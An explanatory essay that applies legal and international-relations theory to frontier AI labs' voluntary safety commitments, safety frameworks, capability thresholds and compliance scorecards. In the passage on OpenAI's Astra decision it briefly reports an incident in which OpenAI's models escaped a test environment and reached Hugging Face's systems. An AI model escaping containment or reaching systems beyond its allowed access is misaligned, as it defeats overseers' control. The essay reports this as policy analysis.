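# Shared norms and mutual recognition among the states and companies developing frontier AI

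## What would count as a shared order without a common government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. Only a handful of companies, known in the field as labs, have the computing power, money and scarce skills to train such models. Most are based in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, or in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The two governments matter as much as the labs because each decides what the companies on its territory may build, sell and export.

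Labs and governments have signed many commitments on developing frontier AI safely, but no common government has authority over all of them. The US Congress can legislate for a lab in San Francisco and the Chinese government can regulate one in Hangzhou, but neither can do much about the other's lab beyond restricting trade with it. The European Union sets conditions for companies that sell in its market, but a company can avoid them by staying out. The United Nations Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN's International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, so a lab can neither bring a case nor be sued there.

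Any rules for the whole group therefore have to hold without an authority above all its members. Lawyers have argued for about two centuries over whether such rules between states count as law. Their debate applies fairly well to AI, because they divided a legal order (a system of rules with accepted ways to identify, change, apply and enforce them) into parts and asked which ones a group can do without.

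### Austin's objection and Hart's answer

John Austin, an English legal philosopher of the early nineteenth century, thought that a group needs a sovereign to have law. He defined law as a kind of command, and a command as a wish backed by the threat of harm. A command counts as law only if it comes from a sovereign, a person or body whom most of society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. States have no such superior. *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart* (Payandeh, 2010) recounts Austin's conclusion that general opinion sets the rules between states and only moral pressure enforces them, which makes them "law improperly so called". The AI commitments fail that test too, so by Austin's standard they would be closer to manners than to law, however admirable they might be.

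H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher whose book *The Concept of Law* (1961) displaced Austin's theory, argued that the theory fails even within a single country. Many legal rules, such as those on making a will or a contract, give people a power to create or alter duties instead of ordering them to do something. Legislators pass statutes that bind themselves, which is odd if a statute is an order to somebody else. Custom can be law although nobody ordered it. Habits of obedience also can't explain why a new legislature's first statute is law from the first day, before anyone has formed a habit of obeying that legislature, or why its predecessors' statutes stay in force after the people who passed them have gone.

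Hart also distinguished having an obligation from being likely to suffer for ignoring it, which Austin had treated as the same thing. A thief who is certain to escape still had a duty not to steal. Breaking a duty is what justifies punishment, so the duty must exist before the punishment. If that is right, the lack of a world police force does not show that states owe each other nothing.

Hart still had to explain how rules between states could work with so little force behind them, and he relied more on facts than on concepts. Individuals are roughly equal in strength and have many opportunities to injure each other, so a society of individuals needs organised punishment. War between states is much more public, may draw in third parties, and has an uncertain outcome, so states already have reasons for caution. States are also very unequal in strength, so organised sanctions would not reliably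 restrain the strongest. Hart therefore thought such sanctions would add little.

This part of the argument applies poorly to AI. An army on the move is hard to hide, but a lab can skip a safety test, or train a model it had promised not to train, without outsiders knowing. If publicity allows states to manage without central enforcement, the parties to an AI agreement need a substitute for it. The usual candidate is verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping the agreement without relying on its word. Hart's conceptual point still holds, though, so labs and governments may have real duties to one another even where nobody can punish a breach.

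### Rules about rules

Suppose five people share a house and expect whoever cooks to wash up afterwards. Hart would call this a primary rule, because it tells people what to do. It may be the only kind of rule they need as long as they know each other well and want much the same things. But if they disagree, they have no agreed way to settle whether leaving a pan to soak counts as washing up, whether they can drop the rule now that someone has bought a dishwasher, or whether Tuesday's cook broke the rule. Hart identified the same problems in any society that has only primary rules: people cannot settle doubts about what the rules are, they cannot change them on purpose, and their disputes drag on because nobody can give a final ruling.

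Hart's remedy was to add secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones. The housemates might agree that the house rules are whatever is on the list on the fridge (a rule of recognition), that a majority can amend the list (a rule of change) and that the leaseholder settles disputes about it (a rule of adjudication). *Notes to Philosophy of International Law* (Tasioulas and Verdirame, 2022) reproduces Hart's own formula, that secondary rules specify how people may conclusively ascertain, introduce, eliminate and vary the primary rules and determine that someone has violated them.

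The same kitchen shows what Hart meant by the internal point of view. A neighbour who watched through the window for a month could record that the cook washes up nine evenings in ten, and could predict the next evening quite well, but would have found only a regularity. The housemates treat the rule as a reason to wash up and as a ground for complaint against anyone who doesn't. Some may follow it from habit or to keep the peace, provided that they use it as a standard. A norm, in the sense that matters for AI, is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect of one another and use to criticise breaches. If every lab publishes a safety report because its customers like to see one, that is a regularity, but it becomes a norm when labs fault a rival for not publishing one.

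For Hart, a full legal system requires that people generally obey the primary rules and that officials accept the secondary rules as common standards for their work. The highest rule is the rule of recognition, which gives the tests by which judges and others identify valid law. No further rule validates it, and it exists because officials use it in practice.

In chapter X of *The Concept of Law*, Hart compared international law with this picture. He thought it was law, since states distinguish legal claims from moral ones, argue over texts and precedents, and treat the rules as binding. But it has no legislature, no court that every state must answer to and no organised sanctions, and he could not find a unifying rule of recognition either. He considered two candidates. The first, that states must keep their treaties (*pacta sunt servanda*), fails because many duties between states do not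 come from treaties. He dismissed the second, that states should behave as they have customarily behaved, as an empty restatement of the fact that states accept certain rules. He concluded that the rules of international law form "not a system but a set". In a set, the existence of each rule depends only on whether states accept it, and they have no general test to consult when they disagree.

The international lawyer Thomas Franck thought that Hart had missed an implication of his own reasoning. States usually take on duties by consent, but the rule that consent binds cannot itself rest on consent. The Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty about treaties, restates the rule, but a state that never ratified it is still bound by its other treaties. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), Franck argued that this duty comes from membership of the community of states. Membership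 brings other duties too. Existing custom binds new states that never agreed to it, and certain peremptory norms override any conflicting treaty, so an agreement between two states to commit genocide would be void. Franck compared these rules to an unwritten constitution like the British one, and said explicitly that the international community has secondary rules of recognition.

Franck makes a strong case for why treaties bind but a weaker reply to Hart's complaint about tests, because he concedes that one can only infer the content of this unwritten constitution from what states habitually defer to. Hart might have called this the same empty restatement.

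Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, was harsher, calling Chapter X a "frustrating combination of insight and obtuseness" in *International Law: 'A Relatively Small and Unimportant' Part of Jurisprudence?* (2013). He credited Hart with insight on sovereignty and sanctions but found him obtuse on secondary rules, and his abstract describes Hart's remarks on their absence as "quite unjustified". Waldron thinks Hart went wrong by taking the national legal system as the model from the first page and treating international law as a borderline case, without asking what a theory of law would look like if both were standard examples.

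Lefkowitz (2017), in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, defends Hart against critics who, he argues, have misread him. He argues that Hart mainly found international law to lack a division of labour, meaning bodies that identify, change, apply and enforce the law on everyone's behalf. On this reading, Hart could accept that states have rules for making treaties, because they still lack anyone who legislates for all of them. The legal philosopher Adil Ahmad Haque, in *International Law: System or Set?*, on the blog EJIL: Talk!, finds this plausible but incomplete, and offers a counter-example. If all states accepted that any treaty ratified by two thirds of them binds the rest, they would have general legislation, and by Hart's own account a test of validity, without a standing legislature. Haque thinks Hart found states to lack a shared ultimate rule, and that institutions are only one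 way to get it. He adds that peremptory norms, which Hart wrote too early to consider, may now supply part of such a rule. A study group of the UN's International Law Commission had concluded in 2006 that international law is a system.

Payandeh suggests judging international law by its functions rather than by how closely it resembles domestic law. If secondary rules matter because they cure uncertainty, rigidity and endless dispute, then one should ask whether anything in the international order does the same. He also points out that Hart compared international law with private and criminal law and barely mentioned constitutional law. That skewed the comparison, because international law is closer in structure to the rules that bind a government at home than to the rules against theft.

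For frontier AI, this functional test is more useful than a test of form, which would only confirm what is already clear, that AI has no world legislature. The functional test can give different results for different functions. For example, a technical standards body might settle doubts about what "adequate testing" means even though nobody can rule on whether a lab did it.

Franck's argument about states does not fully apply to labs. A new state inherits the customs of the community it joins, but a new lab does not inherit its competitors' promises. Unless its home government legislates, it can decline all of them without losing its status as a lab.

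### International society, regimes and the life of a norm

Political scientists have approached the same problem with less concern for what counts as law. Hedley Bull, in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), distinguished a system of states from a society of states. States form a system when they have enough contact that each must take the others' actions into account. They form a society when they are conscious of some common interests and values, regard a common set of rules as binding in dealing with one another, and share in the working of common institutions. Bull used "institutions" to mean settled practices, such as diplomacy and international law, more than formal organisations. Labs clearly form something like a system, since each considers the others when planning its releases, but whether they form a society depends on whether they think they have any obligations to one another.

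Stephen Krasner's 1982 definition of a regime is narrower and easier to meet, because it covers one subject at a time. He defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, around which the parties' expectations converge in a given area. In a regime covering AI and biological weapons, the belief that a capable enough model could help someone make such a weapon would be a principle. A general duty to check for this before release would be a norm, a named test with a stated cutoff would be a rule, and a yearly meeting to revise the cutoff would be a decision-making procedure. Krasner held that a regime survives changes to its rules and procedures, but that changing its principles or norms replaces it with a different regime. Rivals who agree on little else can maintain a regime, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear arms.

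Neither definition explains where norms come from. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) draw on research from political science, law, economics, sociology and psychology to try to explain this. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe a life cycle of three stages: emergence, a "norm cascade" and internalisation. In the emergence stage, committed advocates, called norm entrepreneurs, press for a new standard, often in their own country first. Women's suffrage, for example, started as a demand in a handful of countries. If a critical mass of states accepts the standard, the process reaches a tipping point and agreement spreads widely, which is the cascade. By the internalisation stage, people take the norm so much for granted that complying with it attracts no comment.

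A cascade among labs would differ from one among states. There are nearly two hundred states, so a standard can become general even if a few hold out. Among a handful of labs, a single holdout may have the most dangerous model, and the others may cite it as a reason to drop the standard. The idea of a critical mass may therefore explain how a standard spreads without showing that the standard works.

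Finnemore and Sikkink say that norms cannot be observed directly, but that they prompt people to justify themselves, and these justifications can serve as evidence. For example, the United States kept its landmines in South Korea but went to some trouble to explain why it had to, which they take as evidence that it recognised an emerging norm against landmines. They treat the existence of a norm as separate from any change in behaviour, because otherwise one could not ask whether the norm had an effect.

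They also note that no norm seems bad to the people who promote it. Many people once believed slavery was proper, and the institution depended on that belief. Shared norms about AI are therefore not necessarily good. A common conviction that a responsible lab must stay ahead of its foreign rivals would count as a norm, and it would discourage restraint.

Franck opened an earlier article, *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), by asking why most states observe the rules much of the time when hardly anything compels them to. His answer was legitimacy, by which he meant the belief that a rule came about, and that officials apply it, through the right process. In the later book he names four properties that strengthen this belief. A rule has determinacy when its text is clear. It has symbolic validation when flags, titles, rituals or age mark it as part of the established order. It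 has coherence when it treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules. It has adherence when it connects to the secondary rules of its community. Without that connection, he says, primary rules tend to be mere ad hoc bargains, though such bargains can still bind the parties.

Determinacy, meaning how clearly a rule states what it requires, is the property to check in AI commitments. Franck illustrates it with the law of the continental shelf. A 1958 convention defined a coastal state's shelf as the seabed down to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever the depth of the water allowed the resources to be exploited, so the boundary moved as drilling improved. Franck remarks that this formula in a sense established no rule at all. The 1982 convention replaced it with distances in nautical miles. The vaguer text could adapt to new machinery, but it also made non-compliance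 easier to justify. A lab's promise of safeguards "appropriate to the risk" is much closer to the 1958 text than to the 1982 one.

### Custom, soft law and what an excuse proves

Some international law comes from custom, its oldest source, rather than from treaties. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice and believe they are obliged to, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Both the practice and the belief are necessary, so a practice that states follow only out of courtesy does not become law, even after centuries, and neither does a rule that they praise but none of them follows.

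The fullest working example is the 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. Nicaragua complained that the United States had armed and trained the contras, a rebel force fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had mined Nicaragua's ports and attacked its oil installations. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about multilateral treaties, which kept the judges from applying the UN Charter. They had to rely on custom instead, so they had to explain how to determine what custom requires.

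Both governments agreed that customary law forbids the use of force much as the Charter does. The Court held that their agreement was not enough, because it also had to satisfy itself that practice confirmed the rules states say they recognise. Practice could be imperfect, as long as states generally followed the rule and, when one did not, others generally treated its act as a breach and not as the start of a new rule.

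The next passage matters most for judging any order without a government. If a state appears to break a recognised rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within that rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defence is a good one. Similarly, a housemate who leaves a dirty pan and says she had a train to catch concedes that she ought to have washed it, while one who says he doesn't do washing-up makes no such concession.

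The United States argued that it had acted in self-defence on behalf of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, which it said Nicaragua had attacked. The Court rejected this plea after looking at how the states involved had behaved at the time. El Salvador did not publicly call itself the victim of an armed attack, or publicly ask for help, until August 1984, although the American activities had begun in 1981. The first American measures came months after the Salvadoran government had beaten off the rebels' main offensive. The United States had also never sent the Security Council the report that the Charter requires from a state acting in self-defence, even though it had itself argued there that a failure to report contradicts such a claim. By twelve votes to three, the Court also found that American support for the contras breached the customary duty not to intervene in another state's affairs.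 But by pleading self-defence, the United States had accepted that force between states needs that kind of justification, and to that extent the failed plea supported the rule against using force.

An obvious worry is that excuses are easy to make. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, whom Payandeh cites among the sceptics, argue that whether a state complies depends on its interests. If they are right, an excuse doesn't show that the rule influenced what the state did. The aftermath of the case gives this view some support, because the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply with the judgment.

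Still, the case suggests that a clear rule narrows the range of excuses, even for a party that would like to escape it. The United States' acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded "domestic" matters and let the United States decide which matters were domestic. Franck reports that government lawyers considered invoking this clause, which in his view would have ended the case, but chose not to. He attributes their choice to the clarity of the word "domestic", since no lawyer wanted to stand before fifteen judges and call an attack on Nicaragua's harbours a domestic affair. They used weaker arguments and lost. Embarrassment may not have been their only motive.

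The judges also drew on texts that were not binding by themselves. They cautiously treated states' consent to a General Assembly declaration on friendly relations as evidence that those states believed in the rule against force, and they did the same with the American acceptance of the principles agreed at Helsinki in 1975. Such texts are now called soft law, meaning written commitments that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Most of what labs and governments have put their names to on frontier AI is soft law, including the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary text that the US president and six technology companies signed. The judgment gives equally good reasons to take soft law seriously as a record of what the signatories say they owe and to check how they then act.

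Custom in the strict sense comes from the practice of states, so labs cannot create it by themselves, however regular their conduct. The reasoning about excuses still applies to labs, because it depends only on what people reveal when they defend their conduct. Suppose a lab releases a model without the tests it had promised. If it explains that the model was a minor update and that its policy covers only major ones, it affirms the norm, even though it may have broken it. If it replies that no sensible company can run such tests any longer, it challenges the norm itself. Even the first excuse will gradually weaken the norm if rivals hear it often enough and never object, because the exception will come to replace the rule.

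### Recognition of parties and recognition of tests

The word "recognition" causes confusion because Hart's rule of recognition concerns rules, while diplomats and regulators each use it to mean something different.

Diplomats use "recognition" to mean treating another state or lab as a legitimate party, one whose commitments count and to whom others owe duties. In Franck's account, acceptance by other states and membership of the UN give a state both the capacity to make treaties and the duty to carry them out. A government also expresses this recognition when it formally receives a foreign ambassador's credentials. Companies have no comparable status in international law. States can choose to let them into an agreement, such as the 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which companies signed alongside governments, but no general rule entitles companies to take part.

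To regulators, mutual recognition means that one authority or company accepts another's test, audit or certificate in place of its own, so a manufacturer can test a product once and sell it in both markets. The authority that accepts the certificate has to believe that the foreign laboratory is competent and honest, but it doesn't need a view on the political status of the government behind it. The United States, for instance, has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, yet it has accepted test reports on telecommunications equipment from laboratories there. Conversely, the United States and China exchange ambassadors, but this doesn't oblige either to believe the other's safety certificates.

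Labs can also recognise each other's standing without accepting each other's safety results. Two labs may sign the same declaration, attend the same meetings and address each other as responsible developers, while each still reruns every safety test that the other reports.

### The questions to put to the evidence

For labs and governments, the question of a shared order divides into five smaller ones, which can have different answers.

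1. Are there common rules? Similar language in several documents is weak evidence. The rules have to ask roughly the same conduct of each party, in terms clear enough that an outsider could tell when someone had broken them.

2. Do the parties use the rules to criticise conduct? The evidence lies in complaints and in the replies to them. A breach that draws protest and an excuse counts for the rule. If rivals meet a breach with silence, or copy it, that counts against the rule.

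3. Do they accept each other's standing, and each other's tests? An American lab might accept a Chinese one as a party to a declaration and trust none of its results.

4. Is there an agreed way to make, change and interpret the rules? Many labs publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the lab promises to apply. If each lab can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, and is the only judge of what the text means, then it has made a promise to itself with an audience.

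5. Does anything follow a breach? Punishment by a court is one possibility. Others are lost customers, exclusion from a joint body, or rivals who stop keeping their side of a bargain. In the Nicaragua judgment the International Court of Justice allowed that the direct victim of a lesser wrong may take proportionate counter-measures, but it denied a third state the right to answer with force. Among labs it is often unclear who the victim of a broken safety promise would be, and so who would be entitled to respond.

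## What the labs have promised, and whether they keep it

The leading American labs made their first joint promises in July 2023, when President Biden's White House persuaded seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other five commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models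 can do, research on harm to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope of the commitments between the first two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company some way behind its rivals could build its best model yet without the commitments applying to it. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which closed that gap but still excluded less powerful releases. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

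Four leading developers made a narrower promise at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, when they agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

### The Seoul commitments

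The article appeared as the British and South Korean governments announced a more ambitious text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to it, including the large American labs, Mistral in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that four more had joined by February 2025, for a total of twenty. The only Chinese signatories are Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba ever signed.

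*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, opens with a list of "current best practices" that repeats all eight White House commitments in slightly different words. In the new part, each company agreed to set a threshold at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, monitor how close its models were to it, and describe the precautions that would keep them below it. If no precautions could do so, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each promised to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They could change their approach later, but promised to do so publicly and give their reasons.

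This promise is fairly demanding, but it leaves the most important decision, where to set the thresholds, to each company. It is a bit like every driver in a town promising to choose a speed limit, publish it and keep to it. Drivers could fault each other for having no limit or for exceeding it, but they might still drive at very different speeds. The governments wanted some outside influence on the choice, so the signatories agreed that thresholds "should" draw on input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

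### How a safety framework works

Anthropic had published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight months before Seoul. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, the original version matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, but it has since withdrawn that pledge. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, shows that most work in roughly the same way.

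Suppose a lab worries that its next model could help criminals shut down a power grid. It starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how the harm could happen. For example, someone with modest skills might ask the model to find a flaw in the grid's software, then to write a program that exploits it. The lab then defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this threat would become a serious danger. This might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

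Next the lab tests the model, ideally during training as well as before release. The testers have to work hard to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. If they give it fewer tools or less time than a real attacker would, it will look safer than it is. When the results approach the threshold, the lab adds two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the weights from theft, and deployment measures, such as filters and user monitoring, stop customers from using the dangerous ability. If these are inadequate, the lab delays release, and for the most dangerous abilities it may have to stop development too.

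METR found that all twelve frameworks included deployment safeguards, some provision for accountability and some procedure for updates. Nine had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting deployment. Only seven dealt with elicitation, and only eight had conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model, so they fell short of that promise on development.

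Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it described work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

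OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, and it came up in a decision about a model that nobody outside the company could yet use, which is the order one would hope for. OpenAI also acted on a possibility without waiting for proof. But the August statement gave a second reason for the new safeguards, an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident might well have led to tighter controls even without a framework.

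OpenAI also judged its own compliance, as every lab does under its framework. An internal group, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can override them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar discretion at almost every company. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including a pause in development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision.

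Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, compared the twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Aviation had decades to develop its procedures, and they concede that low scores may be natural in a field this young. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median, so a typical lab could improve a great deal by copying its peers.

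They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. The companies had promised at Seoul to give reasons for changes, so this is one of the few places where an outsider can check their conduct against a specific sentence of the promise. Anthropic keeps a dated log of revisions on its policy page and in the policy itself, which lets outsiders see when a promise has become weaker but doesn't stop the company from weakening it.

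### One biological threshold at three labs

Nearly every framework covers biological weapons, so they are a good place to check whether the labs mean the same thing by "threshold". The table shows the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, the lower of OpenAI's two, and the one Google DeepMind calls its first level of uplift. The wording comes from the versions of the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

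| | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | OpenAI, "High" | Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
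| What the help must achieve | They can make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | They can create a known threat | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios |
| Compared with | No baseline in the definition | Tools available in 2021 | A baseline without generative AI |

These three thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but labs applying them honestly could look at identical test results and disagree about whether they had to act. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a known toxic agent but is of little use for spreading it. That model has reached OpenAI's threshold as worded. It may not have reached Anthropic's, which also mentions deployment of the weapon. At Google DeepMind, the answer would depend on how much additional harm the company expected from an agent that its maker could not spread.

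The baselines could matter even more in the long run. OpenAI asked how much a model adds to what a person could do with the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that wording, a reckless release by one company could make a similar release by the next acceptable, because the second model would hardly be unique in the help it offers. Stelling and colleagues noted that several companies measure risk relative to competitors in similar ways, and warned that the whole group's standards could then decline together.

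The labels also mislead, because a reader can't tell from the word "critical" whether two companies have found the same thing. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the higher of two thresholds. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", so a Google model can reach a critical level with abilities that OpenAI would call "High". Microsoft's scale has four levels, and its "Critical" includes significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled actor seeking a known weapon, which is close to OpenAI's "High". Microsoft also counts someone with a science education as medium-skilled, while Anthropic gave the same education as an example of a basic background.

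The labs also keep revising their policies, so outsiders who want to compare them have to redo the comparison each time. Anthropic replaced the version in the table in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The notes on the old safety levels are now in an appendix. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own definition of cyber risk, which concerns large-scale sophisticated attacks.

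So the labs use the same vocabulary for different rules. In the terms of Krasner's definition of a regime, they share a principle (a capable model could help someone make such a weapon) and a norm (labs should check for this before release), but not a rule that sets one test and one cutoff.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues assessed whether the sixteen signatories of the White House commitments had done what they promised. They split the eight commitments into 30 excerpts and treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had made public by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The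 team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the individual scores. The commitment has three parts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and Google and Amazon, the only others to score, can have met only one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

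The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is partly due to the half of the companies that made no models producing either and were counted as keeping the promise. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. Every company also got credit for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

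These results describe the end of 2024. Since then, several US states have passed laws that require developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, so the law now requires some of what the companies once volunteered to do. Scores on the same 30 questions would probably be higher today, but it would be harder to attribute them to the promise.

### The frameworks due in February 2025

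The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline, 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and even the better frameworks had vague thresholds.

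Some caught up later, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published nothing by November 2025. The signatories missing from METR's list the following month were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of these are far from the frontier and might argue that the commitments concern only frontier models. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which sell general-purpose models as rivals to the American ones.

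xAI is the clearest example of a late framework. The Midas Project named it among the companies that had fallen short in February. By December METR could include an xAI framework in its comparison, so the company did eventually produce the document. It described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and it had no condition for halting development. When reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looked at xAI's practice in June 2026, they found no procedure that connected the breach of a threshold to a decision about release. xAI had also stopped answering the institute's questionnaire. Whatever brought the document about, it seems to have changed what xAI published more than how it decides.

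Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, had still not published a framework, and neither seems to have felt obliged to explain why. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks from frontier models and at times dismiss them. Z.ai defers to Chinese regulation and government guidance, which the reviewers called "complete passivity" on the most extreme risks. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished a state that appeals to an exception within a rule from one that rejects the rule. Z.ai is closer to appealing to an exception, since it accepts that somebody should set standards for it but looks to a different authority. Mistral is closer to rejecting the rule, since a company that thinks the risks are exaggerated has little reason to publish a plan for them.

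The complaint came from the Midas Project, a watchdog that is not a party to the commitments, so its report can't show that the signatories expect this conduct of one another. xAI also remained among the companies that governments ask for promises despite its lateness, and Elon Musk signed the next one at the White House in September 2026.

### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged those results. On its scale, a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0.

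| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies did worse and one did better, but the small changes may not mean much. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed to keep its C+ by 0.02 points, a gap that a few slightly higher marks would have closed. The institute had also added one reviewer and two indicators, on serious safety incidents and military use. The reviewers' written comments are more worrying than the averages. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities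 grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

A low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise, because the reviewers applied their own standards of good practice. DeepSeek got an F and Alibaba a D- partly because they have no published framework, but neither had promised one at Seoul. A company that kept all its commitments could also lose marks for not answering the institute's own questionnaire, or for not endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

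Since June, there has been less for the index to report than the amount of news suggests. Anthropic has issued a new version of its policy, OpenAI has applied its Critical threshold to Astra, and six companies have signed the White House Accord. The next edition will show whether any of these developments persuade the reviewers.

### What the scores miss

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found insufficient public evidence, so their scores do not distinguish companies that did nothing from those that did the work without disclosing it. They acknowledge this, and add that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. The problem is worst for the security of weights, because a company with excellent defences has a good reason not to describe them. Some of those eleven zeros may therefore belong to companies that protect their weights well.

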